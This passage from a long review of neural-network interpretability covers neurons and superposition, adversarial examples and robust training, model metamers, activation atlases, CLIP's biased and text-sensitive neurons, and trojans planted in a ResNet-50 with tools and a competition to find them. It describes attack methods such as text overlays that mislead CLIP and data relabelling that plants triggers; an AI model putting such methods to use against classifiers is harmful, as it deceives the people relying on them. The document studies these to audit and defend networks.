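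Further images supported him. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (Head Topics) lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train among the things that activate the neuron. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK) adds V-shaped flames and reports that rounded shapes push the neuron's activation in the opposite direction. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times) reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it.

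Some of these images are more informative than others. Nobody had claimed that the neuron responds to dobermanns or snails, so it fits both accounts that they don't activate it. The bullet train image shows a shiny vehicle front, which someone defending the old account could count as a sort of car, but the pool table and the flames are much harder to reconcile with that account.

On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay. According to Head Topics, the new version clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their underlying common feature. This changes the claim about the neuron, because a pure V-shape detector would behave differently from a unit that combines the shape with details of cats and cars, as the invented activations below show.

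| Picture | Only cats and cars | Only V shapes | V shape plus details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Car seen at an angle | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pool table corner | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Round-faced cat | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Snail's shell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A response to pool tables rules out the first account. Choosing between the other two requires comparing the strength of that response with the response to a pointed cat, and testing the unit on a round-faced cat or a car seen squarely from the front. Drawings of a bare V, without fur or paint, would help most, as drawings of plain curves did for channel 3b:379.

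### Why both kinds of image misled

The top photographs were accurate, but people described them by naming the objects in them. ImageNet's noun labels encourage this. If the unit combines the V shape with details of cats and cars, pointed cats and angled cars fill the top of the ranking and pool tables rank lower. Pool tables and bullet trains are both ImageNet classes, so anyone who sampled lower activations could probably have found the pictures that contradicted the earlier description.

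Cammarata recommends asking how one would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. This is good advice and would have helped here, but it carries a risk because people can find something in common between almost any two pictures. A fair control would give people random pairs of ImageNet classes and count how often they find an equally convincing link. The pool table matters because it was a test of the V shape on a picture that wasn't the source of the idea.

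The optimised images were misread in a different way. They did contain whiskers and bodywork, and if the image prior didn't put those features there, they raised the activation. But the images could still have something else in common. In the last column of the table, whiskers and the V each raise the activation, so an optimised image would contain both. The diversity term made it easier to miss what the images shared. It varied their texture, which brought out the fur and the metal, but put much less pressure on the arrangement. Most people looking at a varied set of images will focus on the differences, even though the features that stayed the same in this set were a good clue to what the neuron responds to.

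Each kind of image still contributed something that the other didn't. Researchers found the pool table in the photographs, and nobody would have thought to optimise for it. The optimised images were evidence that details of cats and cars matter too. The first version of the V-shape account seems to have underplayed this point, and the revision restored it. Neither kind of image, as researchers usually display it, shows what leaves a unit inactive or suppresses it, and researchers found the effect of rounded shapes by looking at exactly that.

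### How far the new account goes

Cammarata concludes much more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He says that the network has more than a hundred neurons for a pose or shape that cars, dogs and other objects share. He also withdraws the other famous example from 2020, the car that the network seemed to store across a set of dog channels. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

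His strongest evidence comes from training new networks. In the original InceptionV1, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, he judges 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which was replaced in larger versions by several neurons for particular cars. If networks combined unrelated concepts when they lacked capacity, the small versions should have been full of neurons that mixed such concepts.

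For the mixtures that remain, he proposes a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing and gradually comes to respond to related things. In a language model, a neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

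However, a chain like this can connect almost anything after the fact. The ResNet-50 channel that responds to snow at high activations and dog-like animals at lower ones might have grown from snow to sled dogs to dogs, or it might be a mixture. The finished network's top images can't show which happened, but top images from copies saved during training could, because sled dogs should appear before other dogs if the channel grew that way. Cammarata reports that when he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they did spread to neighbouring concepts.

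Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was interested but not persuaded. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and says that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The essay partly accepts his point about the definition. It estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job (a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted as separate poles), but adds that the figure depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for V-shaped cats, cars and pool tables has one meaning only if those count as one thing.

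Nanda also worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have understood all of it. The unit with weights of 0.95 for cats and 0.31 for cars is a simple example. Its top photographs show only cats and its optimised image is very nearly a cat, yet it also responds to cars.

### Evidence from language models

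Two larger studies of language models followed in November. They bear on image networks only by analogy. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion to the essay, studied a version of Qwen3.6 and, much as PURE does, grouped the occasions on which a neuron was active by the circuits involved. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the effect. One neuron responded to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a concept.

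Tigges and colleagues also found that the model depends mostly on strong activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the neurons they studied, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If image networks were similar, strong activations would be a better guide to what a unit does than they seemed to be in ResNet-50, where the 100 most activating photographs accounted for 1.5% of a channel's effect. However, the two figures measure different things, and the top 100 photographs are only 0.2% of the dataset, while Tigges and colleagues kept nearly 8% of activations.

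One of their tests roughly reverses activation maximisation. They started from a written description of a neuron and had a model write text to match, rather than optimising an input and then describing it. The text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that activates the neurons, but not that they capture everything that does. A description that said only "cats" would pass the same test for the unit with weights of 0.95 and 0.31.

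A neuron in a language model adds the same list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state, whatever activated it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, therefore examines what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. An automated description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

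In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In the same study, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a model can spread a fact over many neurons without hiding it among unrelated ones. Such hiding was the idea behind the car stored in dog channels.

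This is a challenge to anyone who judges a unit by its top images. Both photographs and optimised images show only what activates a unit, so neither would reveal "John". For 4e:55, the matching experiment would be to switch the neuron off and see which later channels change. If channels for pointed shapes of every kind change, the network uses the V. If only cat and car channels change, the older description was closer to the truth about the neuron's function, even if the V activates it.

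Sparseness was one of the main reasons for preferring SAE features to neurons, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models give an equally sparse description. They used these neurons to trace circuits directly. This sparseness doesn't make every neuron easy to describe, however.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but objects to the measure of success, because researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. Neurons that look clean on ordinary text or photographs may not look clean on the inputs that matter most for that purpose.

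### What an image can show about superposition

Superposition means that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so an image of one unit cannot establish it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, $p$ and $q$. Neuron A computes $0.71p + 0.71q$ and neuron B computes $0.71p - 0.71q$. Both neurons are polysemantic, and the optimised image for A is a hybrid of the two concepts. But the layer has no superposition, because it has as many neurons as concepts, and a later layer can recover $p$ exactly, apart from rounding, as $0.71A + 0.71B$.

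Two neurons can represent five concepts if the concepts' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. These directions describe the neurons' values before the network replaces negative values with zero.

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Boat | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tree | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Lamp | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron A appears to respond only to cats. Its top photographs are all cats, and so is its optimised image if the overall size of the activations is limited. Yet its layer has a high degree of superposition. Whether an optimised image is hybrid or clean is therefore not evidence for or against superposition.

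This crowding can cause errors that researchers can look for. A car and a lamp together give A an activation of 0.62 and leave B at zero, just as a faint cat would. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar confusion, in which a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at once may treat the result as "apple". If later cat channels responded to a picture of a car and a lamp with no cat in it, and covering either object stopped the response, that would be much better evidence of superposition than any picture of a single unit.

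Photographs are badly suited to this test because superposition is supposed to work only for concepts that rarely appear together, so a dataset is unlikely to contain the combinations that would reveal it. A researcher would have to create them, by pasting one object beside another or by optimising an image to activate both directions at once, and would need an SAE or some other method to choose which directions to try.

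## What synthetic images show about robustness

A network that treats a car and a lamp together as weak evidence of a cat is making an error that an attacker could exploit. Attackers usually look for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered photographs that a network mislabels. Finding one takes the same calculation as optimising an image to activate a unit.

### The shared gradient

Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a photograph $x_0$ as an ostrich. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that raises the ostrich score $s$ as far as possible without exceeding a size limit $b$:

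$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le b} \; s(x_0 + \delta)$$

An attacker alters a photograph by following the gradient of a network's score, with a limit on how much the image can change. Activation maximisation follows the same gradient, but usually starts from noise and has no such limit. The faint patterns that fool a network on a photograph are therefore much like the noise that appears in an image optimised without an image prior.

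A prior removes this noise, but Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that it may also suppress features the network uses. This objection is fair, because if adding a faint pattern makes a network classify a school bus as an ostrich, the network is responding to that pattern, however meaningless it looks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of this noise networks accept. They started from random noise and raised the probability of a class until it passed 90%. After repeating this many times, they calculated how many directions the resulting images varied in:

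$$d = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the images along one principal direction. Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 9, 1 and 0 give about 1.2.

| Network | Values per image | Dimension of photographs of one class | Dimension of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, small images | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
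| ResNet-50 | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

For CLIP, the target was similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". The images reached a similarity of 0.6, about twice what photographs typically reach, and all of them looked like noise. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension.

The starting noise already varies in every direction, and images that needed little change kept most of that variety. The figures therefore describe the images that optimisation reaches from noise, and a different starting point might lead to different images. They show that almost any noise can be adjusted so that these networks classify it with high confidence, but they do not show that the networks depend on such patterns when labelling photographs.

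### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes. For each training photograph $x$ with label $y$, it finds the change that increases the loss $L$ most, then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le b} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training data.

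Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks this way and optimised images to activate units in the second-to-last layer, with no image prior. The images were mostly meaningless for an ordinary network but showed recognisable patterns for the robust one, where optimising for a given unit produced the same pattern from different starting images. In the examples they present, the test photographs that most activated a unit contained the same pattern, so the two methods agreed.

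They also changed one photograph to make its activations in that layer match those of an unrelated photograph. With an ordinary network, the activations could match while the first photograph looked almost unchanged. With the robust network, the first photograph came to resemble the second, even when the second showed a kind of object absent from the training data.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust ResNet-50 to generate images. They started with a random blurry image that had the average statistics of a class, then adjusted it to raise the class score. The resulting images scored 259 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, compared with 233 for BigGAN. But they did worse on a measure of distance from real photographs, scoring 36.0 compared with 7.4 for BigGAN, where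 lower is better. They explain that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often influence other classifiers too. A recognisable image may therefore still owe some of its score to patterns that people don't notice.

A partly robust network can still produce unrecognisable images. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks trained on small images. One labelled 43% of test images correctly under attack, but its optimised images still looked like noise. Another labelled 71% correctly, and its optimised images included a recognisable horse, dog and deer. These were the classes whose accepted images had the lowest dimensions, from 80 to 140. The optimisation stopped as soon as the probability passed 90%, so a longer run might have removed some of the noise.

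### Better features or smoother gradients

Researchers disagree about why adversarial training has this effect. *MAGIC* (2022) describes one view that the network learns higher-level features and another that training only keeps its gradients closer to the directions in which real images vary.

A linear unit shows how the second could happen without the first. Its weights might combine a part of size 3, along directions in which photographs vary, with a part of size 4, along perpendicular directions in which they don't. The weights then have a total size of 5, so a change of size 1 to the image can alter the activation by up to 5. The size-4 part makes up 64% of the gradient's squared length, so the optimised image is mostly noise. If adversarial training removes that part, a change of size 1 can alter the activation by at most 3, and the optimised image becomes clear. But the unit's activation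 on every photograph stays the same apart from a constant, so a dataset search would return the same top-activating images.

Several results fit this account. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) averaged a network's output over copies of the image with random noise. Optimising images for this smoothed network also produced recognisable objects, without adversarial training. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports convincing visualisations from networks with a built-in limit on how steeply their output can change. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) propose a more precise condition, that the network be less sensitive to changes that make an image unnatural than to changes that keep it natural. They prove that gradients then lie approximately along the changes that keep the image natural, and they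 found this pattern in networks made robust in three different ways.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the link in reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks directly to have gradients that make sense to people, and the networks became more robust. But none of these experiments changes the gradients while holding the features fixed, so the features may have improved as well.

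Evidence also suggests that adversarial training does more than smooth the gradients. Engstrom and colleagues had to change an image far more than the limit used in training to match another photograph's activations, so the effect extends beyond the neighbourhood of each photograph. The classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used was also only 45% accurate on ImageNet, well below an ordinary ResNet-50, whereas accuracy on photographs would not change in the linear example. The drop suggests that adversarial training also removes faint patterns that help ordinary networks label photographs, though some of the drop may just reflect a harder training task.

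If ordinary networks use such patterns, the noise in their optimised images is evidence about how they work on photographs. A researcher could test this by taking a large set of photographs, subtracting however much of the noise pattern each one contains, and running the network again. If the activations barely changed, the pattern would matter mainly under adversarial attack.

Superposition might explain both the vulnerability and the noise, because small changes to many overlapping concepts could add up to a large effect on one of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed the robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet-18, it could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition,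 which complicates this explanation. The effect depended on how complex the task was relative to the network's capacity.

A clear image from a robust network is evidence about that network, but an ordinary network trained on the same photographs may work differently. Researchers also use robust networks as a kind of image prior. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to measure distances between images, so that its edits follow changes people would notice.

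### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks. They recorded a photograph's activations at one stage of a network, then changed the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activations.

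Later stages receive only the matched stage's output, so they also respond to the photograph and its metamer in the same way, though earlier stages may process them quite differently. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and if, on three measures, the two images' activations matched much better than those of random pairs of training images.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so chance was 6.25%. For all ten ordinary networks in the main experiments, people recognised metamers from early stages well but were close to chance on those from the last stages. Many of the last-stage metamers looked like static, although the networks labelled them as reliably as the original photographs. Results were similar for four networks trained without labels and two trained to depend less on texture.

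An image that looks like noise to people can produce activations in a network similar to those of a cat photograph. Photograph collections don't contain such images, and random noise wouldn't match thousands of activations by chance, so a researcher has to construct them. Searching photographs for similar activations would mostly return more cats, or at least other recognisable things, which would wrongly suggest that the network ignores roughly the same differences that people ignore.

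Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognisable, though still less so than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size didn't. Feather and colleagues found that adding a smoothness penalty while making metamers for an ordinary network also helped, but less than adversarial training did, so adversarial training does more than remove rough noise from the image. The smoother-gradient explanation is still possible, because a penalty on the image doesn't change the network's gradients.

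More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. The two were correlated across 26 networks (0.73), but mainly because the adversarially trained networks differed from the rest. Across a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet one had metamers that were far easier to recognise. That version filtered out fine detail before downsampling, which ordinary networks often fail to do.

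Other networks usually couldn't recognise an ordinary network's late-stage metamers either, and how well they did closely predicted how well people did. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network rather than required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by matching several networks at once. With groups of convolutional networks, even late-stage metamers could look natural and be recognisable. Groups of transformers produced images that were neither. Groups of robust transformers produced natural-looking images that still scored low on recognition, so judging whether images look natural is a poor substitute for testing whether they can be recognised.

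Late stages may not be the only place where networks differ from people. *MAME* (2025), which used people's responses to guide its search for metamers, found that people and networks agreed well on high-level features but differed in low-level processing.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) tested how much an image can change while still activating a single unit. They started from an image that strongly activates a class unit and searched for one that keeps the unit active but differs as much as possible in its pixels or in an earlier layer. They used the flexible generator from the monkey experiments with an evolutionary search. On a robust ResNet-50, maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and maximising it in a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the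 number of objects. The units weren't completely invariant to these changes, as the pixel version lowered activation by 34% on average.

In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, the robust network's images were easier to recognise than the ordinary network's at every depth. But the gap narrowed in deeper layers, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. The most activating images did not show this trend. People recognised those from the robust network about as well as photographs, so a researcher who looked only at them would have overestimated how closely the network agrees with people. The trend also depends on the kind of adversarial training. When the training limited the largest change to any one value instead of the overall size of the change, other networks trained that way recognised the deeper images at least as well.

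### Activation atlases

A metamer reproduces the activations of one photograph. To get an overview of the activations across a whole dataset, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded all the channels of a layer at one random position in each. A program then placed similar lists of activations close together on a flat map. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and optimised an image for each average.

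They also estimated which class each cell supports. If $h$ is the list of activations and $z_c$ is the score for class $c$, the estimate is

$$h \cdot \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h},$$

which multiplies each activation by the rate at which raising it would raise the class score, then adds up the results. An atlas thus combines the two methods, because photographs determine which activations to examine and optimisation shows what they represent. Averaging can mislead if a cell contains unlike activations, since the image may then show a mixture that no photograph produces. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features.

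To compare "frying pan" with "wok", "Activation Atlas" arranged the cells by how much more each one supported one class than the other. The wok side included something that looked like noodles, which suggested that adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan would make the network call it a wok. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that noodles in the corner of the image fooled the network 45% of the time.

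Carter and colleagues tested ten patches for each of their comparisons on 1,000 training photographs. The network reclassified about two in five photographs as the intended class, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for the patch. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that the effect didn't come just from covering the original object. The network might associate woks with cooked food in general, so patches showing other foods would be a useful second comparison for the noodles.

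A search of the training photographs might also have suggested the noodles, because the researchers suspect that these photographs show noodles more often in woks than in frying pans, which would make noodles a spurious cue. In another example, one cell that supported "great white shark" seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". A search would have been much less likely to reveal this, because the top-activating photographs for the shark class would presumably show sharks.

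An atlas includes only activations that the sampled photographs produce, so it would miss the noise that metamers expose. Its images also use the priors from *Feature Visualization*, which remove much of that noise.

### Adversarial images that people can describe

Most adversarial examples look like noise, which makes it hard to learn anything from them about ordinary objects. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used a generator to find attacks that people can describe. They altered the activations inside BigGAN so that it produced a patch, pasted the patch over a sixteenth of each photograph, and used the gradient of the target class to guide the changes to the activations. They optimised the patch to work on many photographs, in random positions and after changes such as blurring and rotation, and added a penalty to discourage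 fine noise.

Patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that a real object with coloured circles would do the same, so they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee", with a probability of 55%, to "fly", with a probability of 97%. In the same way, they found that a blue object could make the network label an Indian elephant as African. Other patches linked a particular type of skin to the class "bikini".

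The patch might have worked through a faint pattern unrelated to the circles. An ordinary photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern, so the photograph's success supports the description. The traffic light test doesn't show how often the trick works, because the researchers tried up to ten natural objects for each attack and presented the six most successful photographs out of 50.

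Some patches also worked when printed. The researchers chose the ten most effective from a new set of 100, printed them and photographed each beside nine objects. The network gave the target class an average probability of 31%, compared with only 0.24% when a small natural picture of the target class was digitally pasted into a photograph.

Casper and colleagues also optimised ordinary class images to see whether they would give the same clues. The fly images contained little that resembled a traffic light, and the African elephant images were no bluer than the Indian elephant ones. This may be because a class image shows what is typical of a class, and similar classes share much of that. A photograph of a bee already contains wings and legs, so a patch that gets it classified as a fly has to add something else. The researchers relied on their own judgement and compared only six images per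 class, so a larger set might have contained the clue. But the comparison suggests that the best image for finding an error may depend on the photograph that the error starts from.

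## Finding learned biases and planted triggers

Sometimes an ordinary class image does expose an error. Mordvintsev and colleagues made their 2015 dumbbell images to check that a network had learned the object's essential features and ignored the rest. The muscular arm in the images showed that the network had not ignored irrelevant features.

The arm in the optimised dumbbell images is a spurious cue, since a dumbbell is still a dumbbell without one. Top-activating photographs would probably have shown arms too, but the arms wouldn't have aroused suspicion, because photographs of dumbbells also show gym benches and other things that may not affect the score. In the optimised images, the arm almost certainly raised the score, because the simple image prior used to make them can't have produced an arm.

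The image doesn't show how much the arm affects how photographs are classified, or whether an arm alone would be labelled "dumbbell". The post suggests that none of the training photographs showed a dumbbell without an arm, but this is a guess, since it doesn't report how many did.

The case for synthesis is even stronger for a *trojan*, a hidden response to a particular trigger that someone plants in a network during training. If the trigger is a sticker that appears in none of the probing images, searching those images cannot reveal it, but optimisation could in principle generate it.

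### Social associations and written words in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions from the internet. For each neuron they studied in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, they examined optimised images, top-activating images, and the English words that activated it most when written out as pictures. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable and another 18% to be polysemantic.

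Many of these neurons respond to a subject in almost any form. One responds to people dressed as Spider-Man, comic drawings of him, spiders and the written word "spider". Goh and a colleague discovered it in the top-activating images, so the whole line of work came partly from looking at photographs.

To get separate pictures of such a neuron's facets, the researchers trained a simple classifier on early-layer activations to distinguish a theme, such as faces, from other images. They then optimised images to match the theme as well as activate the neuron. The objective weighted each early-layer activation by its effect on the neuron, which filtered out much irrelevant content. Even so, a face in the result is weak evidence that faces matter most to the neuron, because the optimisation rewarded faces.

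The two kinds of evidence complemented each other for a neuron that responds to Adolf Hitler. Its optimised image showed swastikas and what looked like a Nazi salute, which made the main subject obvious. The neuron also responds to historical documents and to loosely related things such as German food. The response to food matters to someone looking for bias, but the optimised image showed no sign of it.

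Optimisation could also reveal things the researchers didn't know to look for. An image for a South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which turned out to be the title of a South African television drama.

Researchers labelled more than 400 photographs from across the activation range of a neuron they called "East Africa", without knowing how strongly each one activated it. The word that activates this neuron most is actually "Ghana", which is in West Africa. The strongest activations came mostly from flags and country names, but the much more common medium activations seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. This probably wouldn't have been visible in the top nine photographs or in an optimised image.

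In a similar exercise with a Donald Trump neuron, images related to black and gay rights strongly lowered its activation, but the sample contained only four of them. The researchers therefore searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each before looking at any activations. These images also lowered the activation, typically to between 3 and 6 standard deviations below zero.

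OpenAI's summary of the study lists more troubling cases, including a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. To check whether one such link extended beyond a single neuron, Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's activations for pictures of words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 words. The activations for "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 to those for "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror". Goh and colleagues treat such findings as warning signs, since a neuron for a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily make the network's output prejudiced. For instance, a neuron that responds to hate speech might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

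Because CLIP responds to written words, adding text to a photograph could change how a classifier built on it labelled the image. Goh and colleagues tested this by writing a short text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7% or 8% of the pixels, and counting how often the classifier switched to the intended label.

| Text added | Intended label | Success rate |
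|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The "shark" attack was found by trying short class names one after another, which required no pictures of neurons. The other three came from looking through neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular text. None of these three texts is the name of its class, so trying class names would have missed them.

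### Planted trojans as a test

Nobody knows how many of CLIP's associations the researchers missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They put 12 trojans of three kinds into a ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes through ImageNet after altering or relabelling a small share of the photographs.

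| Kind | Trigger | Example | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley face → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | Jaguar fur → "vizsla" (a dog breed) | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph. The rest work only on photographs of one class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan.

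The researchers compared nine synthesis tools. Four used ordinary activation maximisation, targeting either the class unit or ten units in the layer before it. For each target, one version optimised the picture in frequency space and the other adjusted a small network that draws it. A fifth tool, TABOR, reconstructs trojan triggers, and a sixth optimises patches that fool the network when pasted into photographs. The last three were the 2021 method that makes such patches with BigGAN and two methods built on it. One of these retrained the generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searched 265,457 real pictures for ones with activations similar to those of the synthetic patches, then kept the ones that fooled the network best.

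The participants were split into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw ten images per trojan from a single tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine tools. Participants chose each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single tool, people were right 49% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 42% of cases.

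SNAFUE, the two generator methods and the class images produced by the small network were among the best tools. TABOR and the two frequency-space versions showed no convincing success, even though most published visualisations use the frequency-space method. Images of the ten inner units helped less than images of the class unit. Casper and colleagues think that several units usually respond to a trigger together, and that many of the images were irrelevant to it. No tool worked for the style trojans.

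Casper and colleagues also tested 16 dataset-based tools, all of which produce heatmaps, on photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location. Most tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector, and only occlusion, a form of masking, consistently did. The researchers conclude that synthesis achieves more with less. However, the two tests are too different to compare directly, because one measured how well heatmaps located a patch and the other asked people to name a trigger they had never seen.

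The study didn't test top-activating images, which might have revealed some of the trojans. To plant each natural-feature trojan, the researchers relabelled about 850 training photographs, or one in 1,500, that already contained the trigger object. For one trojan, they relabelled photographs containing forks as "cicada". Someone who ranked ImageNet photographs by the trojaned network's "cicada" score and skipped the real cicadas would very likely notice the forks. The argument that the dataset lacks the trigger therefore applies to the pasted patches and probably to the styles, but not to objects such as forks.

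Trojans may also be easier to find than natural faults, because planting one tends to create an unusually strong association. But SNAFUE also found some natural faults in a ResNet-18 without trojans. For example, the network could misclassify an envelope as a carton when a cat was added to the photograph, and a tandem bicycle as a tricycle when a young child was added.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark also included four secret trojans, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest whose two challenges were to beat the 49% record on the 12 known trojans and to guess the four secret triggers. The table combines entrants' guesses with the ranking in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

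| Entry | What it gives people | Rank on known trojans | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a retrained generator | 1 (new record) | 4 |
| FEUD | Optimised patches, described by CLIP and redrawn by a diffusion model | 2 | 3 |
| TextCAVs | Lists of words | 3 | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Images optimised pixel by pixel | 4 | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Real pictures | Not ranked | 1 |

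Guessing a secret trigger is closer to a real audit than choosing from eight options, although the entrants knew that the triggers existed and were natural objects. The Prototype Generation team reported that maximising the class score tended to hide a trojan behind stronger features of the class, which may be why ordinary class images had done so badly in the benchmark. The team switched to a target based on the direction of the activations, but this didn't entirely solve the problem.

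TextCAVs found all four triggers without generating images. It learns a linear map from CLIP's representation of a word to the activations of the network under study, which gives each word a direction in activation space. It then calculates how quickly a class score rises along that direction. A word such as "carrot" is suspicious if it raises the "drum" score in the trojaned network but not in a clean one. This works only if the right word is among the candidates, which were words a language model listed as related to each ImageNet class.

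RFLA-Gen2, the other entry that found all four, also used a clean network. Comparing the two networks helps find planted triggers because the clean one doesn't have them. It would be much less useful for finding biases that come from the training photographs. If both networks learned from the same pictures of arms and dumbbells, both would probably associate arms with dumbbells, and the comparison wouldn't reveal that bias.

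### Audits with diffusion models

DiG-IN, which steers the whole process of a diffusion model, can also compare networks. Augustin and colleagues searched for images $x$ with the largest value of

$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x),$$

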